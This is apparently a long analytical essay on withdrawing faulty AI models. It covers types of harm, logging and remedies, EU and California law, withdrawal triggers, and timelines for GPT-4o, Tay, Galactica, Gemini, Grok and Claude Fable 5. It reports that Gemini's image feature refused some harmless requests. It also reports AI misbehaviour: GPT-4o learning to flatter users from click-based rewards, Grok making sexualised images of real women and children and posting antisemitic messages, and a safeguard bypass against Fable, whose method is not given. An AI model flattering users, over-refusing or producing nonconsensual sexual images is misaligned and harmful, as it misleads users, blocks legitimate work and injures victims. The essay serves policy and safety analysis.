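Information is especially hard to take back, as OpenAI found in the same contest in 2026. Its model had developed a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Training often ends with a cooldown, during which the learning rate falls towards zero. The new method, PowerCool, lowers it along a power curve instead of a straight line. With a power of 1.2, for example, the rate halfway through a cooldown to zero would be 0.5^1.2, or about 44% of its starting value, compared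 with 50% on a straight line.

The GitHub post that OpenAI closed was a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. Closing a pull request is a weaker step than deleting it, because a closed one normally stays readable. Even deletion would have come too late for the contestants who had already read it. The six records that cite the pull request took 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps.

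Claude set the 2,930-step record during Prime Intellect's experiment. According to OpenAI, Claude saw the post, used the method in its entry and credited the source. The idea had therefore passed to a competitor's model without anyone copying weights or training on outputs, and deleting OpenAI's model would not have affected Claude's entry.

The six citations may understate how far the method spread, because they cover only people and models that set a record and gave credit. Prime Intellect lists a learning-rate power of 1.2 for Codex's last run too. That run, which reached 2,950 steps, is not among the six, so Codex may have used PowerCool without appearing in OpenAI's count.

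A correction would also have spread unevenly. Prime Intellect found that neither agent reliably checked for new pull requests once a run had started. If PowerCool had contained an error, an agent that had already read it might have missed a later correction and built on the error for days.

OpenAI could have asked contestants to remove PowerCool from their entries, but they would still have known how it worked, because the idea is short enough to remember after one reading. Nobody can memorise a database of a million customers, but a reader can save a copy just as easily. In both cases, removing a post keeps the information private only if nobody has read or saved it yet.

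### Harms that end, harms that people can repair, and permanent harms

Some harms stop when the developer withdraws the model. If a chatbot is rude to customers, for instance, switching it off ends most of the trouble. Other harms, such as a wrong invoice or a security flaw in a company's code, last until somebody repairs them or compensates for them. Others are permanent, such as a death, a leaked secret or a published intimate image.

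In the formula for expected harm, *r* is zero for a harm that stops when the model is withdrawn. For a repairable harm, *L* lasts until the repair, so quick repairs reduce the total harm even after the withdrawal. New people can keep seeing an intimate image, so *L* may have no end. A death does its full harm at once, and withdrawal can only prevent further deaths. Developers have to rely mainly on testing, small stages and fast detection to reduce permanent harms.

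Many harms don't fit into one group. A leaked password is a secret, but unlike a leaked diagnosis, it can be changed within a minute. Even then, the leak may do permanent harm if someone uses the password to copy private letters before the owner changes it. Files that an agent deletes can be restored only if the customer has a backup, so whether the loss is permanent may depend on what the customer did long before the fault occurred.

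A single fault can cause both temporary and lasting harm. A child who gets 2.2 times the right dose of one medicine may be drowsy for an afternoon, while the same error with another medicine could cause lasting injury. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the flattery stopped, but anyone who had quit a job because the model encouraged them to might not have got it back. Repayment can compensate a customer for a $200 purchase, but someone who lost their savings may have had to sell their home before the money arrived.

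These cases suggest that a developer should classify a fault by the worst harm it could plausibly cause rather than the most common one. They also show that some harms become permanent while people decide what to do. A fast response therefore needs to include both ending access and telling customers about the fault while they still have a backup or can return a purchase.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

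Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. On December 24, 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit posted images with Grok without the poster's permission or knowledge. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos, and Grok published the results on X.

The trend grew quickly after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, each estimated how many were sexualised.

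| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | A random 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

Both teams used AI to classify the images, and the Times also checked a selection by hand. The nonprofit's broad definition of sexualized images included people in swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the nonprofit did not look at users' requests, so its total includes images that Grok made from a text description alone. Neither estimate gives the number of people harmed, because one person may appear in many images and some images may show invented people.

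The estimate for children is less certain. The nonprofit found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Because the sample contained so few such images, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but that figure is the middle of the range.

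X restricted the feature in steps. Conger and colleagues report that it limited image creation to paying users on January 8, which greatly reduced the number of images. Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* dates this change to January 9 and notes that paying users could still digitally undress people. On January 14, three weeks after Musk announced the feature, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. The next day, Grok's separate app and website were still producing nude images of real people.

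The Times estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Authorities in India and France had responded to the images by January 2. At that average rate, X would have prevented about 1.2 million of the 1.8 million images if it had switched the feature off that evening.

X was unusually well placed to remove the images because it ran the site where Grok had published them. Even so, Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on January 15. If the sample was representative, about 6,800 such images were still accessible. Some images also remained available at their direct file addresses after X removed the posts, because a post and its image are separate files and a service has to delete both.

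People who reported images had mixed results. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported several images of herself. X removed some and replied that others broke no rule, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. The writer Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges in a lawsuit that after she reported images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes that her claims are unproven. If they are true, hiding the images made it harder for her to check whether they were gone.

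Outsiders can't easily count the sexualised images that remain. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research into such images by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems. Months after xAI's promises, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The platform keeps new images private by default and hides when users made them, so an outsider who finds one can't tell from the page whether it is left over from January or shows that the restrictions failed. Nobody knows how many copies people saved to their own devices, where X can't delete them.

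### What a developer can do afterwards

Most remedies depend on logs. A useful log records the time, the account, the request, the output and the exact version of the model. If the old and new versions share a name during a staged rollout and the log contains only that name, the developer can't tell which customers got the faulty version. For an agent, the log should also list every action and keep the previous contents of anything the agent changed or deleted.

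At 10 kilobytes per task, 100 million tasks a day produce one terabyte of text logs, and storing 30 days of them would cost less than $1,000 a month at typical cloud prices. Privacy is a better reason than cost to keep fewer logs, since they contain people's medical questions and business secrets, which someone could steal. But a developer that keeps logs for only 30 days and discovers a fault 100 days after release can't identify anyone affected in the first 70 days.

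Logs also help with repairs. OpenAI could replay its model's misbehaviour against new safeguards only because it had enough information about the original sessions, though it could not reconstruct their environments perfectly.

A developer needs a current address for each account to notify customers, but the people harmed may not be customers. In the dosing example, the developer can write to a clinic, but only the clinic knows which child received which dose. In the Grok case, the user who requested an image was often a stranger to the person in it. X could have notified the account that posted the original photo if it had recorded which post each edited image came from. This would have missed people whose photos someone else had posted or a user had uploaded to Grok's app.

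Deletion requires a record of where each output is stored. To help other sites find copies, a developer can also save a fingerprint of each image when the model creates it. An exact fingerprint changes if someone alters a single pixel, so engineers use perceptual fingerprints, which stay almost the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. Other platforms can then check uploads against a list of fingerprints without receiving the images. In Britain, platforms may soon have to take a step like this. The media regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

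Fingerprints can't find copies that stay on people's phones and are never uploaded. Deleting an image also wouldn't remove its influence from a model trained on it. This matters if xAI reused abusive outputs to train Grok, as a complaint reported in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* alleges. Deletion can also destroy evidence that victims need, so a developer should first preserve what the law allows and restrict who can see it.

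Compensation requires connecting a particular output to a particular person's loss. A log can show that the model produced an image and who asked for it, but the victim may have to prove the consequences herself. Going to court can also draw attention to the images. A federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI keep their names secret, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a judge refused to pause a proposed class action over the images or move it to Texas.

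Virginia and Oregon have sued the companies behind Grok, accusing them of misleading consumers about its safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. Both cases were unresolved in early December 2026, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

The developer must also be able to pay damages. If courts awarded $1,000 for each of the 1.8 million images in the Times' estimate, the total would be $1.8 billion. If X had first offered the feature to 1% of its users, and they had used it at the same rate, the total would have been $18 million. A developer could estimate this liability before each stage and set the money aside or buy insurance.

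## Whether a developer that can withdraw a model will do so

A developer that expects to pay for a model's harm has a reason to withdraw it. But it may not have to pay any damages for years, while a withdrawal starts costing it money the same day. O'Brien and colleagues expect the cost of withdrawal to affect developers even before an incident. A company that wants to avoid withdrawals may neglect the tools for carrying them out, or demand too much evidence before using them.

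### What a withdrawal costs the developer

If a developer withdraws a model and has no earlier version to offer, revenue from the model stops at once, and customers who need a working service may move to a competitor and stay there. Contracts can add to the loss. A service agreement that promises 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a four-hour pause to investigate an alarm would breach it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts exempt emergencies, because otherwise the developer will be under pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

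Competition makes withdrawal even less attractive. If one company withdraws a model while its rivals keep theirs, it loses customers, and the public may gain little if the rivals' models have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest copying shipowners, who pool money in clubs that cover members' large losses. A similar club could pay part of an AI company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. It would need strict rules on membership and payment to keep careful companies from subsidizing careless ones.

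Customers also come to depend on the model. Withdrawing it can break the products they have built on it, and in some industries people could die as a result. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more customers adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within days of release, before customers had built much on them. A developer whose model schedules operations in hundreds of hospitals would find it much harder to withdraw the model that quickly, and its customers and shareholders might press it to keep the model available.

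### Doubt about whether the fault is real

When an alarm first goes off, the developer often can't tell whether the model has a fault. Strange answers might instead come from a broken filter or a customer's own software. Suppose that withdrawing the model for a day costs the developer $20 million, and that leaving it running for a day does $100 million of harm if it has a fault. Taking all of the harm into account, the developer should withdraw the model once the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. But if it expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, withdrawal saves it money only when that chance exceeds 80%.

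Harm continues while the developer waits for the extra evidence. If each day's evidence doubles the odds that the fault is real, going from 20% (odds of one to four) to 80% (four to one) takes four days. At 1,000 harmful events a day, as in the earlier example of a full release, another 4,000 would occur in that time.

A developer may have unselfish reasons to wait. If the withdrawal would also cost customers $30 million, the total cost is $50 million, and someone who cared equally about everybody would wait until the chance of a real fault reached 50%. Still, managers who want to keep a model running can always ask for one more test, and people outside the company have difficulty knowing whether they need it.

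### Collingridge's dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described a more general version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The larger effects became clear only after people had arranged much of their lives around driving.

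Lawmakers face the same difficulty with AI. An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early precautions might prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

A staged rollout eases the dilemma if a fault appears before customers depend on the model. Suppose a fault takes 30 days to notice, and a typical customer takes 60 days to build a product on a new model. If the first stage lasts 45 days, the developer finds the fault while only a few customers have the model, and most of them could still do without it. If the first stage lasts ten days, every customer has had the model for 20 days when the developer finds the fault, and many are already building on it. If the harm takes two years to appear, as a gradual loss of skills among doctors might, no stage that a company would accept is long enough.

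Staged rollouts can also make the dilemma worse. A trial without incident wins customers' trust, and the first people to get access may be those whose work matters most. OpenAI gave Astra's cybersecurity features first to organisations that protect critical infrastructure, so even at that small stage, a sudden withdrawal could have done more damage than taking a chatbot away from as many ordinary users.

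Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and preferred technologies that people could easily correct after finding a mistake. His view gives a developer a reason to slow how quickly customers come to depend on a new model, as well as how quickly they get access to it. For example, the developer could keep the previous version running, and let customers use the new model for important work only after they have shown that they can manage without the new model.

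### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT to replace an old product with a newer one, not because it had found a new danger in GPT-4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got the model back.

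Some users said that the removal of GPT-4o had disrupted their work. OpenAI (2026) later explained that these users wanted more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to another model. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and some on Reddit compared its removal to losing a friend. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work. The complaints do not show how many people were badly affected, but OpenAI evidently took them seriously.

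The complaints about warmth are hard for a developer to weigh. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, and in April OpenAI had rolled back an update that made it too flattering. If users enjoy a fault in a model, many will oppose its removal, perhaps including some whom it harms.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after its first attempt, this time with 15 days' notice. It had also made its newer models friendlier and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that was hundreds of thousands of people. The model remained available through the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had improved in response to the complaints, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

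A developer with a dangerous model can't spend six months preparing users for its withdrawal. Users might accept a sudden withdrawal more readily if the developer told them about a serious fault, so OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o after protests does not prove that it would have done the same had it withdrawn the model for safety reasons. But a developer that acts on an early suspicion has little evidence to show users, and would have to withstand similar protests while unsure that it was right.

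OpenAI also promised to be clear about what is changing and when. That is a good policy for ordinary retirements, but customers may take it as a promise of advance notice. A developer should say plainly that it may withdraw a model without notice in an emergency.

### Who can order a withdrawal in the EU

A public authority can order a developer to withdraw a model when the developer would prefer not to. If the order covers every company whose model has the same fault, none of them loses customers to the others.

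The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal narrowly, as any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after organisations have begun using it. Cutting off existing API customers would therefore be closer to a recall than a withdrawal. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments, has the same definitions.

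Both definitions concern AI systems, such as ChatGPT, rather than the models inside them. But the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. It is unclear what a recall would require of a developer that had released a model's weights. The definition for systems depends on a measure's aim, whether or not it succeeds. If lawyers applied that definition to models, a developer might comply by deleting its download page and asking users to stop using the model, even though many copies would stay in use.

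Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which the July 2026 amendments left unchanged, lets the Commission request that a provider withdraw a model. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. Since August 2, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

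Even the largest fine, three per cent of annual turnover, may cost a developer less than withdrawing a model. It equals about 11 days' turnover, so a company that earned everything from one model would lose more by withdrawing it for two weeks. Christoph also describes the Commission's AI Office, which handles these cases, as seriously short of staff, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

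The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides a faster route that lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on August 10. However, the Commission needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. If the developer of a dangerous model had followed every rule, the Commission would have to make a request under Article 93 instead.

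The July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems. With some exceptions, it can withdraw or recall a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model. It can do the same with systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A company that ignores an order can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it delays. If the system earns more than that each day, obeying could still cost the company more than the penalty, though it could also face other fines.

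All these powers concern the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking European users, as OpenAI once did with users in Italy, and keep serving the model everywhere else.

### California's shutdown bill and its replacement

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models promptly, and to have this ability before training began. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), each developer would also have had to describe in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer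 to comply.

The duty to shut down covered only the copies and derived models that the developer controlled, so a developer that had released its weights would not have broken it by failing to stop other people's copies. The developer would still have had to consider those copies before the release, because the bill prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or its derivatives would cause mass casualties or similar harm. This division is sensible because a developer can decide whether to release weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.

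The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down models that customers ran there. This might have stopped some copies that the developer could not reach. But the rule would have covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 calculations a second, thousands of times the speed of an eight-chip server that can run Llama 3.1 405B.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in September 2025 he signed a less strict law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also protects whistleblowers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) adds that violations can lead to civil penalties.

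SB 53 does not require a kill switch, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* points out. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. A report may lead to public pressure on the developer, but it does not take the model out of use. A fault that causes 1,000 harmful events a day could cause 15,000 before the 15-day deadline.

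| Law | Who can order a withdrawal | What the order can reach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| AI Act, Article 75 as amended in 2026 | The AI Office | Most systems whose maker also made the model, and systems in very large platforms or search engines |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, if the attorney general sued | Models and derivatives that the developer controls |
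| SB 53 | Nobody, since it sets no shutdown duty | Nothing; developers publish their plans and report incidents |

### Deciding in advance

A developer can decide when it will withdraw a model before anyone is arguing over a possible fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend written triggers. In one of their examples, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then hold an emergency meeting and decide to restrict the model to safety-critical customers and return everyone else to the previous generation.

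The plan should also name who can make the decision. In the scenario of the model that hijacks other customers' requests, the fault appears while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team shuts the model down without waiting, because the company's plan allows it. Some companies give similar authority to many employees. Any worker on a Toyota production line can trigger a stop, and Amazon lets customer-support staff pull a product from sale when buyers report defects.

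OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer be able to justify them. These conditions could serve as triggers for withdrawal if OpenAI also committed to acting on them. Without that commitment, managers still have to decide what to do when they have the most to lose from withdrawing the model.

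The main objection to triggers is that they will cause needless withdrawals. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and each alarm takes the model down for a day. That would cause between three and four needless withdrawals a year. If serious faults occur once every two years and the monitor catches 90% of them, about eight out of nine withdrawals will be needless.

Such a trigger could still be worth having. At $20 million each, the false alarms would cost the developer $73 million a year. If the trigger brings a necessary withdrawal forward by four days, and each day gained prevents $100 million of harm, it saves an average of $180 million a year. But if each false alarm also costs customers $30 million, the total cost rises to about $183 million a year, slightly more than the trigger saves.

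Better triggers can make false withdrawals rarer. If the developer adds a second, independent monitor as accurate as the first and withdraws the model only when both agree, a false withdrawal happens about once in 27 years. The pair still catches 81% of serious faults. Real monitors are rarely this independent, because a sudden change in how people use the model could set off both. O'Brien and colleagues propose matching the response to the evidence, so that the developer tightens a filter after a weak signal and shuts the model down only after a strong one. This also helps keep staff from getting so used to false alarms that they ignore a real one.

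Medical researchers accept that some pauses will prove unnecessary. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused Covid-19 trials after participants fell ill, without knowing whether the treatment was responsible. But restarting can be slow. O'Brien and colleagues note that AstraZeneca needed permission from regulators in five countries to resume one trial. A developer that wants staff to act on early warnings should therefore decide in advance what evidence it would need to restore the model.

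Publishing the exact triggers for withdrawal would make it easier to hold a developer to them, but also easier for others to abuse them. In the hijacking scenario, an automatic limit cuts off most customers when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. A rival who knew that number could try to trigger the cutoff by marking good answers as unsatisfactory. The developer could instead publish the kinds of events that lead to a withdrawal and who makes the decision, and give the exact numbers only to an auditor.

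Triggers are also of little use if staff have never carried out a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for likely and severe incidents, including ones nobody has foreseen. A developer could include customers in a rehearsal by moving them to the previous version for an hour at an announced time. Customers whose products failed would learn that they needed a fallback, and the developer would learn how long the switch took. A rehearsal would be least disruptive during the first stage of a rollout, when few customers have built anything on the new model.

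## The record of withdrawals and how long they took

Developers can learn how long a withdrawal takes by rehearsing one, but they rarely publish the figures. Outsiders mostly have to rely on real incidents that a company later explained or journalists reconstructed.

A complete timeline of a withdrawal would show when users first had the faulty version, when someone first saw a sign of the fault, when the developer decided to act, when a first measure reduced the harm, and when the last user lost access to the faulty version. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users comes close.

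### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the next two days. OpenAI says it was clear by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback therefore ended around Tuesday, April 29, five days after the first users received the update.

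OpenAI took about three of those five days to notice the fault. It then acted within hours, and the rollback took most of the remaining time.

ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at that point, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the rollback. The rollout took about a day, so everyone already had the update when the two days of monitoring began. If OpenAI had stopped at 1% of users over that weekend, the update would have reached about five million people at most. But it would also have drawn about a hundredth of the complaints, so staff might have needed longer to see a pattern.

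### Why a small test had not stopped the update

Before the rollout, OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small number of users, comparing people who got the new version with people who kept the old one. It looked at how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used ChatGPT. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

The test was probably large enough to reveal the fault, since flattery was common in the new version, but OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. In the last phase of training, the company has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.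 Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained partly on their clicks can learn to agree too much. It will then do well in any test that counts the same clicks.

A bigger test would not have solved this. Suppose users approve of 80% of the old version's answers and 84% of the new version's, because the new one flatters them. With 10,000 ratings for each version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about one percentage point, so the company can be confident that users prefer the new version. With a million ratings, it would be more confident of that but still wouldn't know that flattery was the reason.

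Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model on the strength of good numbers despite a few people's unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

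In terms of the five premises, the small stage exposed the fault but the developer did not notice it. Most of OpenAI's remedies were meant to help it notice such faults. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is someone's judgement. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would comment directly. Volunteers can explain what is wrong with an answer instead of only giving it a thumbs-down, though people who sign up to try new models may not be typical users.

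OpenAI also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who found ChatGPT strangely enthusiastic that weekend had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

### Tay, Galactica, Gemini and Grok

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and press reports said Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that a group of people had coordinated an attack on Tay within its first 24 hours. He said Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users and opened it to a wider audience once it was comfortable with the results. He also said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Tay's release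 was therefore staged in a sense, but the early testers do not seem to have included people determined to make it misbehave.

A week later Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, and it posted more strange messages before the company took it down again. So a developer that withdraws a model also has to make sure nobody restores it by mistake.

Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on November 15, 2022, with a website where anyone could try it. Scientists quickly showed that it wrote convincing nonsense and invented references. Meta's team paused the public demo two days later, on November 17, but said the models would stay available to researchers. Meta could not have recalled the copies of the weights already in circulation.

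Google's chatbot Gemini had been able to draw people for about three weeks when users began sharing historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google acknowledged the problem on February 21, 2024, and paused the feature the next day. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The feature had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The rest of Gemini stayed available during the pause. Google began restoring images of people in late August, six months later, starting with paying customers.

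In July 2025, after an update to the software around the model, Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI said that the update had brought back old instructions, which led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and said that Grok had run with the old instructions for 16 hours. It had to delete the offensive posts separately, and people had already taken screenshots of them.

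### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and withdrew it that Friday because of an order from the US government. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable's underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

It began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, June 11.

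Accounts of the next day differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true if the early conversations were requests and the call was an ultimatum. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which fits the official's version.

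Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models without government approval, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. It did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

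IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notice to customers, is timestamped 12:50 a.m. on June 13. That is 8:50 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday if the site uses Coordinated Universal Time, as seems likely. Amazon's cloud service posted its own notice 36 minutes later, which IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., some four hours and 40 minutes after the order arrived.

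This withdrawal was much faster than Anthropic's 2025 routing correction, which took two weeks to reach all customers of Amazon's cloud. Revoking access is simpler than repairing a fault, and this time Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. It could also still offer customers Opus 4.8 and its other models.

Still, four hours and 40 minutes does not measure how quickly Anthropic can switch off a model. Its executives spent part of Friday arguing with officials, and the company had to read the order and work out how to obey it. The technical work may have taken only a small part of that time.

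It is also doubtful that Fable had a serious fault. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist it shared Amazon's report with, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough, and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

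Anthropic objected in its statement to "recalling" a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. This was a withdrawal rather than a recall, because only Anthropic and its hosts had copies of Fable's weights. The company could therefore withdraw the model in an evening and later restore access.

Reversing the withdrawal took much longer. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, nearly 19 days after users lost it, though customers of outside cloud services waited longer. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the product was slightly less useful to some customers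 when it returned.

### The public cases side by side

The table gives Eastern Time for Fable and dates alone for most other cases, because the companies published few exact hours.

| Case | Start of exposure | First sign of the fault | Decision | First mitigation | Complete removal | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | March 23, 2016 | Within 24 hours | Not published | None before removal | About 16 hours after launch | Microsoft; press reports for the 16 hours |
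| Galactica | November 15, 2022 | Not published | Not published | None before removal | Demo on November 17; weights never | Meta |
| Gemini's images of people | Early February 2024 | Google acknowledged it on February 21 | February 22 | None before removal | February 22 | Google |
| GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | Testers uneasy before release; clear by April 27 | April 27 | New system prompt late on April 27 | About April 29 | OpenAI |
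| Grok's posts | July 7, 2025 | Morning of July 8 | July 8 | Not published | 16 hours after the update | xAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | By June 11 | Government order on June 12, 5:21 p.m. | None before removal | June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic for the release; Herrera and Nolan for the first sign; Anthropic for the order; Axios for the removal |

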